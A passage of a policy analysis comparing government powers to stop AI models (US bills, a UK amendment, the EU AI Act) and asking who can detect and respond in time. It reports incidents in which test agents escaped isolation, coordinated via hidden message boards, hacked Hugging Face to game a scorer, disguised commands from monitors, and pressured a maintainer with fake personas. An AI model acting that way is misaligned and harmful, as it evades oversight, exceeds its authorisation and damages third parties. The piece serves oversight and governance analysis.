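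That last definition is broad. It includes a system that disobeys an instruction in a high-stakes setting, one that changes its own safety restrictions without permission, and one that gains unauthorized access to its own weights. A hospital assistant that ignores one instruction arguably meets it. A model that gives plausible but wrong answers without pursuing an unintended goal would count only if the deaths or losses reached the threshold.

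After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. It must also tell operators and users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them. All this must happen "as soon as practicable", with no deadline in hours. The Secretary then checks compliance, by inspection or other means, and reports to Congress.

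The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, but the petition does not suspend the order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and if no answer comes, the petition counts as refused. If an order arrives on a Monday and the company petitions on Wednesday, the system may stay off until the following Monday while the petition is pending. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The text sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for switching the system back on.

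A company that breaks the act's ordinary requirements risks a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that defies an emergency order risks up to $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty is more than 14 times its daily revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the same penalty is about 15% of daily revenue, and paying it might be cheaper than stopping. But the Secretary can also refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to intervene.

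### What the bill's wording leaves open

H.R. 9917 would give the Secretary much of the authority that the fallback role requires, but no duty to use it. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" order action, so a Secretary who has clear evidence of a covered incident and does nothing would break no rule. A pilot in command, by comparison, is accountable for failing to take over.

The bill would also leave out most of what happens to users after a shutdown. It requires the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and to consider measures such as moving a dependent operation to a backup system or to an earlier version of the model. But the Secretary could still write rules that require no backup. Under such rules, if an order stopped the model that handles appointments for 20 hospitals, the developer would have to notify the hospitals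 but would have no further obligations to them under the bill.

The list does have one useful feature, a graduated response. The Secretary could require companies to be able to slow a model down, reduce its computing power or disable one capability, as well as shut it down. In an emergency, a hospital may be much better off with a slower booking system than with none.

It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the two incidents that prompted it. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, another American developer, broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began inside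 a test. OpenAI also had not released the model.

The more sensible reading of the bill is that the exclusion does not cover the agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which did not include Hugging Face's servers, and an exclusion for tests should not protect a test that has escaped its environment. But OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies because the agents were still carrying out the test when they attacked. The bill does not define "other structured testing" or specify whether "outside" refers to where the harm happened or to the activity that led to it. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exclusion once a system affects anyone who did not agree to the test.

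The definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of computing, but a company is covered only if it offers "such technology" to others. OpenAI could be covered because it offers other large models, but the text leaves unclear whether the Secretary could then order the company to stop a model it uses only in-house.

The June action also fits H.R. 9917 poorly, because the bill allows an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. Lutnick acted because of what foreign users might do with the models, and Anthropic said it knew of no case in which the reported method of bypassing its safeguards had led to harm. The sponsors write that their bill addresses the problems behind both events and describe the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the text that Lieu's office published is narrower. If it became law unchanged, a Secretary who wanted to act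 on a serious warning would probably still have to use export law.

### The other American bills

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day as H.R. 9917, comes closer to covering both cases. It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an "emergency order" to suspend or restrict a developer's work if that work "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order could cover a model's development or internal use as well as its deployment. Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

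Each bill gives the power to a different cabinet member. If Congress passed both, two secretaries could order the same model stopped but neither would have to, a situation close to the volunteer's dilemma. H.R. 9917 requires Homeland Security to consult Commerce before it acts, which should reduce the risk that each assumes the other has taken charge, but it doesn't settle which of them must act first.

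Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to build a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. The bill would give no official the power to make a developer use the switch, even if the developer chose to keep selling a dangerous product. Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on September 16, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it, as any single senator can under that procedure, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

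A group of senators led by Majority Leader John Thune has discussed letting the government block the release of unsafe models through the federal courts. Reuters reported in September that the negotiators had not yet settled how much power the government would have. Going through a court would add a check that the June action lacked, and probably some delay. The delay matters less before release, when no hospital depends on the model yet.

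None of these bills had passed by early December. H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on January 3, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it without her Republican co-author's agreement. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. Trump can still veto a bill, and his remark about existing authorities suggests he might.

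### Britain's last-resort clause

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would let British ministers acquire "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system that runs in one. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it with 11 co-sponsors, including Labour and Conservative MPs.

The power would depend on two decisions by a minister. The government would first have to make regulations creating it, which NC12 would permit but not require. In an emergency, the Secretary of State would then need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

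- that something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- that an AI system running in a data centre had caused this or contributed to it;
- that the result posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

A reasonable belief is easier to establish than the finding in H.R. 9917 that an incident has already occurred. The catastrophe also does not need to have happened yet, but some compromise does.

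NC12 would require more preparation for a shutdown order than the American bills. Its regulations would have to make data centres install shutdown equipment, set up secure communication with the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Such exercises could expose a gap like the one in the flight 1549 crew's training before an emergency does. Before a data centre could restart, its operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent of the exercises or the restart procedure.

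The minister would have to report a shutdown to Parliament within seven days, with reasons, and try to arrange a debate in each House. If an operator failed to comply with the regulations, the minister could also close premises or have systems turned off. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

A power over data centres helps when the model's developer is abroad or has lost control of the weights. An American company cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, but a minister can order a British data centre to stop running its copy. However, the data centre may also run unrelated services such as payroll, medical records and websites. Shutting down only the AI system would be much less disruptive, if the operator can isolate it.

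In practice, the power would also not extend to models run abroad. A Liberal Democrat MP told the Commons, in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), that about 55% of central government organisations have over 60% of their systems in the cloud, mostly with two American providers. If a British service runs on a model in Virginia, a British minister can order the service to disconnect but has no practical way to switch off the model. The debate took place on June 16, four days into the Fable 5 shutdown, in which Lutnick had shown that an American official could remove a model from every British user without asking the British government.

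NC12 was one of many amendments before the Commons that day. The government did not propose it, and such clauses normally need government support to pass. By August 26 the bill was in the House of Lords, where Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether one of the bill's main definitions covers generative AI models, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Peers would have less reason to ask this if the bill already contained an explicit power to shut such models down, so her amendment is evidence, though only indirect, that NC12 failed.

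Some of the government's amendments in the Lords concerned a different part of the bill, which would let ministers give directions when national security is at risk. They included a new clause on directions about vendors. It is uncertain whether a minister could use such a direction to make a data centre switch off a model. NC12 states that power openly, which is an advantage.

Another amendment in the Commons debate would have capped the number of customers in a sector that one managed service provider, a firm that runs other organisations' computer systems, could have. The cap would have applied at the point where the provider's failure would seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. A similar rule for AI could prevent all 20 hospitals from relying on the same model, so that a stop order would affect fewer of them at once.

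### The European Commission's power over models

Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives the European Commission the power to request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding tools, can do many different tasks. The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026.

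The Commission can enforce such a request by fining a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion. Under H.R. 9917, the maximum penalties would reach that amount only after the same company had defied an order for 75 days.

The conditions for intervening are also loose, since the Commission may act "where necessary and appropriate". Before requiring a provider to reduce a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the EU as a whole, the Commission must evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated grounds for concern. The article sets no such condition for a restriction, withdrawal or recall, although a court would presumably expect the Commission to show why a milder measure was not enough.

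The Commission's procedure is slower than the one Lutnick used. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and can make the provider's commitments binding. Before imposing a measure, it must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, but it can skip this step in urgent cases. The procedure suits a model with a lasting safety problem, such as weak safeguards against misuse. No one has tested whether the Commission could use the urgent route within hours.

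Article 93 applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so it covers Anthropic and OpenAI. It also covers open-weight models. The Commission can make the developer stop distributing the weights, but a recall cannot retrieve copies that people have already saved. Like the British power, this one is discretionary, so the Commission does not have to request a recall even when it has found a serious risk.

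### How the powers compare

All these powers are meant for large dangers, and an ordinary failure can fall below their thresholds. Suppose the model that handles bookings for the 20 hospitals starts sending patients to the wrong clinics. H.R. 9917 would apply only if the errors caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage, or if the system was pursuing a goal of its own. The export rules would not apply, and it would be hard to call the risk catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act. NC12 might apply if the disruption to hospitals was severe enough. The Commission could act under its looser test, but perhaps only after hearing from the developer. The hospitals themselves could stop using the model the same day.

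The developer's home country also has much more power than the others. Lutnick's letter removed Fable 5 from users everywhere. The Commission can remove a model from the European market and a British minister could shut down a British data centre, but neither could make an American company switch a model off in the United States.

| Power | Holder | Trigger | Speed | Reach | Duty to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
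| US export-control letter (used in June 2026) | Secretary of Commerce | Risk that a model reaches foreign military intelligence | Hours | Foreign users of American models, or all users if the company cannot separate them; little effect on open weights or foreign models | No |
| H.R. 9917 (in committee) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has already occurred | As soon as practicable; a petition does not suspend the order | Companies that meet the cost and revenue tests, with no exemption for foreign ones; cannot retrieve downloaded weights | No |
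| FRONTIER Act (under revision) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Emergency order | Frontier developers, including their internal use of models; cannot retrieve downloaded weights | No |
| NC12 (proposed in the Commons) | UK Secretary of State | Reasonable belief that an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | Immediate direction; report to Parliament within seven days | Data centres in Britain, including any foreign or open-weight models they run | No |
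| Article 93 of the EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | Where necessary and appropriate | Normally at least ten working days for the provider to respond; less if urgent | General-purpose models on the EU market, including foreign and open-weight ones; cannot retrieve downloaded weights | No |

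## Who would know in time that control must be taken back

An official can use a stop power only after learning that something is wrong. A pilot in command usually learns of a problem quickly, from the instruments, the crew or air traffic controllers. In an economy, the signs of trouble are spread across organisations that cannot see into each other's systems, and the person with the power to act may see none of them.

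### Three levels of awareness

In 1995, Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, published what became the standard account of situational awareness. She divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The crew of flight 1549 perceived the loss of thrust within seconds. They never fully understood the damage, but the captain could project that the aircraft might not reach a runway.

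For society-wide delegation, perceiving starts with an inventory of which services depend on which models. Understanding means knowing what those systems are doing and whether separate anomalies share a cause. Projecting includes predicting what will happen once people start switching systems off.

Suppose a booking model shared by 20 hospitals starts sending patients to the wrong clinics. Each hospital can see its own bad bookings, but someone has to work out that the 20 sets of complaints come from one model. The developer might do this if enough customers complain. Someone also has to foresee that the hospitals will all switch the model off and call the same staffing agencies, which cannot supply them all, but neither the developer nor any one hospital has a reason to know this.

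A complete inventory would still miss some failures. Organisations increasingly let their AI agents deal with the agents of suppliers and customers, and the Australian Government's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) warns that failures can emerge from those interactions. Every organisation could watch its own agents closely and still miss the fault. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists monitoring of the AI ecosystem among its research priorities, which suggests that in July 2026 such monitoring was still more a research topic than a working service.

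### The time test

Awareness also has to come early enough to be of use. People can take back control only if

detection + understanding + decision + execution < time until the harm is irreversible

where both sides count from the moment the fault begins. Quick detection is worth little if the decision then takes a month.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes the same condition in its definition of control. By that definition, people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and interrupt the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". The paper calls for AI developers to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. If a developer finished a new version every three weeks but needed four weeks to check each one, unchecked versions would pile up even if nobody skipped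 a check.

The right-hand side of the test varies widely. A hospital can rebook a wrong appointment the next day, but nobody can make copied data secret again. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "persistence" for the difficulty of interrupting harm once a loss-of-control event has begun, and treats it as separate from severity. Slow harms allow more time, but their early signs are easier to explain away. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), a scientific panel on AI set up by the UN General Assembly noted in July 2026 that policymakers face this difficulty, because they need sound evidence before they act but may not get it until action can no longer help.

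The four stages need not run in order. Staff can stop a system first and work out afterwards what it was doing. This shortens the left-hand side but causes some unnecessary stops.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face that helped prompt the AI Kill Switch Act is documented well enough to try the test on. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

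| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response at the time |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
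| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it; testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems | It cut off the intruder's access on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face knew that the intruder was an AI agent, but not whose | It disclosed the attack publicly |
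| July 17 | OpenAI had learned of the disclosure | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual internal activity | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | It told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

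OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. By then, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. So for five days, the police had a complaint about an attacker nobody had identified. The July 13 date comes from Philipp Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline.

A team at OpenAI had seen the messages and the unauthorised internet access about 46 days before the attack reached Hugging Face, and responders connected the June alert to the same kind of message board 14 days before it did. Yet on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several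 warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it had found before the test restarted on July 7. The decision to restart depended on what its staff expected to happen next, which was presumably that the fixes would end the trouble, but the agents had a new message board by the next day. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by the UN panel, write that engineers did not understand the wider significance of the May traffic until an audit in July.

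OpenAI's response clearly failed the time test for the attack itself. Agents in the restarted test reached the internet just after midnight, Coordinated Universal Time, on July 8. They first obtained internal credentials from Hugging Face's systems at 4:38 a.m. on July 11. OpenAI therefore had about 76 hours in which stopping the test would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face. It began to stop the test nearly 12 days after the agents reached the internet. Detection took eleven and a half of those days, and the decision to stop took only a few hours.

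OpenAI needed ten days to be sure it had switched everything off, even though it owned the models, the computers and the building. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked away the weights. It stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, and on July 29 it found and shut down one further version. A government minister ordering the same shutdown from outside the company would be unlikely to get it done faster.

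OpenAI's staff did not know an attack was under way, so they did not end it. Hugging Face shut the agents out, but only after they had downloaded four of its private code repositories. Many of the agents had already stopped on July 12, when their runs ended for reasons outside investigators could not establish. The harm was limited partly by Hugging Face's own defences and possibly by luck.

On July 19, responders stopped the test before they knew that Hugging Face was involved, whereas on June 27 they had understood a fair amount and let it continue. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on July 20, when they compared notes. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, and that the name of one of OpenAI's servers had turned up in its own investigation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts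 that Hugging Face had by then reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing which model was behind them. OpenAI had the agents' records but had not identified the victim.

The companies were already in touch on July 17, and comparing credentials that day might have identified the attacker three days sooner. But OpenAI was asking as a customer worried about its own data, and no third party had both companies' information.

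### How far outsiders could check

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days between July 29 and August 16. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could deceive it.

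The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to do much of the reading. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised which command it was running, though always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to verify it. If agents can falsify even part of their own record, anyone who depends on that record could start with the wrong facts.

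METR's investigation also did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. The account of who noticed what in May and June, and who decided to carry on, therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's word. It is believable because much of it embarrasses the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a full check. METR took no payment for its work apart from free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months.

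The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on September 21. According to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief draws on both companies' disclosures, METR's work and wider research, so it adds little independent evidence about this incident. But Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes it as finding failures in monitoring and response as well as in the technical barriers. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel also warns that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people could stop more capable ones. The panel does not predict severe loss of control or estimate how likely it is.

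### The Medicare portal and the reporting deadlines

In a second case, the delay was longer. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. The government therefore went at least 72 days without knowing, and OpenAI knew for between 10 and 40 of those days. During that time, no Australian official could have decided to take back control.

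Several laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, and one bill would do so. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will cover companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, once the EU's rules for these systems apply. California's SB 53 has covered developers of the most powerful models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027.

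| Measure | Usual deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| H.R. 9917 (a bill) | 15 days | The US Secretary of Homeland Security |

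Some incidents have shorter reporting deadlines. The EU will allow ten days after a death and two days after serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

All these deadlines start when the company knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened, so they limit how long it can take to tell the government but not how long it can take to find out. In the Hugging Face case, nearly all the delay came before OpenAI made the connection. It told the victim that same day and the public a day later, well within every deadline. In the Medicare case, the delay after OpenAI found out was at least ten days, which would have broken a 72-hour limit. Whether it would have met a 15-day limit depends on when in August OpenAI found out.

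If the reporting deadline had started running earlier, officials would have received a report before the attack. A 15-day deadline starting from the late May sighting would have produced one around June 10, a month before the attack, and a 72-hour deadline starting from the June 27 alert would have produced one by June 30. But neither event looked like the incidents these laws describe. California counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that leaves notes for other agents would probably not qualify.

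If legislators lowered the threshold, officials would receive many reports of odd behaviour that came to nothing. OpenAI's own responders could not tell in June that the odd behaviour mattered, and a state emergency office with less information would probably have done no better with a single report. But if several developers sent it similar reports, the office could compare them and see a pattern that each developer had dismissed.

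None of the recipients automatically gets the reports that go to the others. In the EU, national authorities must pass reports of serious incidents on to the European Commission, which will let it see incidents from across the Union. California may share the reports it receives with the federal government. The UN panel still concludes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. In the Medicare case, if all four measures had been in force, each would have directed OpenAI's report to an authority in Europe or the United States, and none would have required the company to tell Australia.

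### Attempts to see more of the system

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has tried to turn scattered incidents into a common warning scale. Its paper *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows the method that intelligence services use to warn of approaching threats. Analysts first agree on indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying if they occurred, and then look for indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours.

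The seven indicators include deception, manipulation of people, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. Less obvious ones include "goal misgeneralization", in which a system competently pursues an aim that worked in training but is wrong for the new situation, and "drift", in which a system's good behaviour wears away gradually over successive deployments. The indicators determine the world's place on a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, at which control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work.

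In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied the scale to that summer's incidents. It covers the Hugging Face attack, three cases in which Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems during tests, and a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in its own testing. In that last case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The Institute for Security and Technology rated the incidents at Level 2, which means either isolated incidents outside the laboratory or several research findings that point to the same indicator.

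That rating can be disputed on the scale's own terms. Level 3 describes multiple incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments, and the institute found the same indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources, in all of these cases. Level 4 lists, among other features, three or more indicators in a single case, and the institute identified three in the British case. But Level 4 also lists widespread incidents, and it is unclear whether a case must show every feature or only some. Careful analysts could rate the same summer 2, 3 or 4. This ambiguity matters little while the scale is used to draw policymakers' attention, but it would matter a great deal if a law tied an emergency power to one of the levels.

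The scale is also slow. The rating appeared on August 6, more than three weeks after the attack ended, and relied on what the companies chose to disclose. It can help people judge whether the general situation is getting worse, but an official deciding whether to stop a particular model that afternoon needs something quicker.

Financial authorities have worked on tracking which services depend on which suppliers. Since January 2025, EU rules have required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to supervisors. A supervisor can use the registers to count how many banks rely on one cloud company. AI models may be harder to trace, because a bank can use a model inside software it buys from another company, without having a contract with the model's developer.

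Surveys fill some of the gap. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's two main financial regulators, asked firms about their use of AI. The regulators learned roughly where AI was in use and that about a third of the uses came from outside suppliers, but 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. Earlier surveys took place in 2019 and 2022, and at that pace a model could become widespread and be replaced between two surveys.

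The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, reported in October 2025 that most of them were at an early stage of monitoring AI, with gaps in their data and no common definitions. Finance is among the most closely supervised parts of the economy, so the regional health authority in charge of the 20 hospitals is unlikely to know more about its own dependence on AI than a central bank knows about the dependence of banks.

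### Whether developers should do the watching

Developers can reasonably argue that outsiders will always be slower. A developer can read its agents' activity in real time, including their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes as it works), and can end a test without asking anyone. METR needed OpenAI's permission, premises and data, and published its findings more than six weeks after the attack. Even safety tools built by others often depend on the limited test data that companies disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

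OpenAI's new procedures strengthen this argument. The company is extending automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning to all work where a model has access to tools, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff who respond cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. If that works as intended, OpenAI would need about one of the 76 hours it had available. It also claims that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face if it had been running in July.

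The claim is plausible but deserves some caution, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this very attack and METR has not tested the claim. Extra warning alone would not have been enough, since the June 27 alert came two weeks ahead and staff let the test run. The more important change may be that, under the new procedure, responders who are in doubt need a reason to continue a test, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

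How quickly a developer detects a problem also depends on whether it thinks to look. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that none of the summer's incidents took place under real-time monitoring. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found break-ins dating back three months, to April. A shared reporting channel could prompt such searches without an attack large enough to make the news.

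Developers also see only part of what is happening. Hugging Face found the July intruder before OpenAI did, and in the British case the maintainer of a software project recognised the deception and blocked it. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor the copies that other people run. Developers also can't learn how many hospitals have kept their schedulers by reading their agents' reasoning.

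The developer is therefore best placed to detect a misbehaving agent and make the first stop, because an outside official would usually be too slow. But linking one company's alert to another's break-in, and warning everyone who depends on the model, requires someone who receives reports from many developers and from the organisations they affect. The 30-minute rule also has no outside oversight, so OpenAI, which wrote it, can relax it if the pauses become too frequent or too expensive.

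## Who has a legal duty to take over, and who gets the blame

No law requires OpenAI to keep its 30-minute rule. Officials who have the power to order a stop may use it, but they don't break the law if they do nothing. A pilot in command, by contrast, has both the power and the legal duty to act.

People who know in advance that they have a duty to take over can train for it, ask for equipment or turn down the job. Blame is assigned after something goes wrong, and it can fall on someone who had none of those chances. Suppose the AI that assigns a city's ambulances fails one night, and an inquiry finds that a supervisor could have pressed a stop button. Whether she deserves the blame depends on whether anyone had told her this was her job and whether she had dispatchers who could take over.

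Lawmakers have assigned duties of this kind in the EU's AI Act, in driving automation and in British banking.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The act's main provision on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or dispatch ambulances. People must be able to oversee these systems while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, and override or reverse its output. They must also have a stop button or similar control that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". This assumes that a safe state exists. Ambulance software can halt safely only if dispatchers are ready to take the calls, and Article 14 does not require anyone to employ them.

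Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. None of the official stop powers includes a duty to stop, but this one falls on the deployer as an organisation. The overseer must be able to stop the system, but neither article makes that person answerable for failing to do so.

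Neither article requires a deployer to publish its overseers' names or tell the people affected who they are. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. But the chart may not show who is on duty overnight, or whether that person can stop the system without a manager's approval.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Until then, these articles do not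 require deployers to appoint an overseer.

Even when the duties apply, they will cover each system separately. Suppose the 20 hospitals sharing a booking model are in the EU. An ordinary booking tool probably falls outside the high-risk list, but one that ranks emergency patients by urgency would be on it. With a tool of that kind, each hospital would have to appoint its own overseers and suspend its own system if it became dangerous. No one would have to check how many hospitals relied on the same model, or whether the region had enough spare schedulers.

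The act also doesn't specify how much warning an overseer should get. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding rules, calls for mechanisms to help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, but gives no times. Regulators of self-driving cars have had to be more exact, because a car on a motorway covers more than 30 metres every second.

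### A driver with ten seconds' warning

The driving automation standard J3016, from the engineering standards body SAE International, uses the term "fallback-ready user" for the person in a car that drives itself under some conditions but may need someone to take over. This person may stop watching the road, but must be able to drive and must respond to a request to take over or to an obvious fault in the car. More highly automated vehicles don't need a fallback-ready user because the system has to reach a safe stop by itself.

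The standard has no legal force of its own, so regulators had to decide what the car must do for its user. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When such a system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take control by issuing a "transition demand". Meanwhile it keeps driving, and it must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a stopping manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. In a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

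Ten seconds is a short time for someone who has been reading to take over the driving. The NTSB's simulation of flight 1549 allowed 35 seconds for the pilots' decision, though a driver usually has a simpler one to make. Under the regulation, if nobody takes over, the car stops, turns on its hazard lights and stays where it is until someone acts.

The car also has to check that its fallback operator is available. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or steering, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after at most 15 more seconds it issues a transition demand. It also issues one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. Article 14 does not require a hospital system to check that its overseer is available.

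### Moving the duty to a company

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes further and moves much of the responsibility from the driver to a company. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, which will often be the manufacturer. This entity has general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. A public register records the entity responsible for each vehicle.

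The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". What that person answers for in criminal law changes during a handover, under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*:

| Stage | Who or what drives | Does the user answer for how the vehicle drives? |
|---|---|---|
| The system is on and has made no demand | The vehicle | No, with narrow exceptions such as tampering with it |
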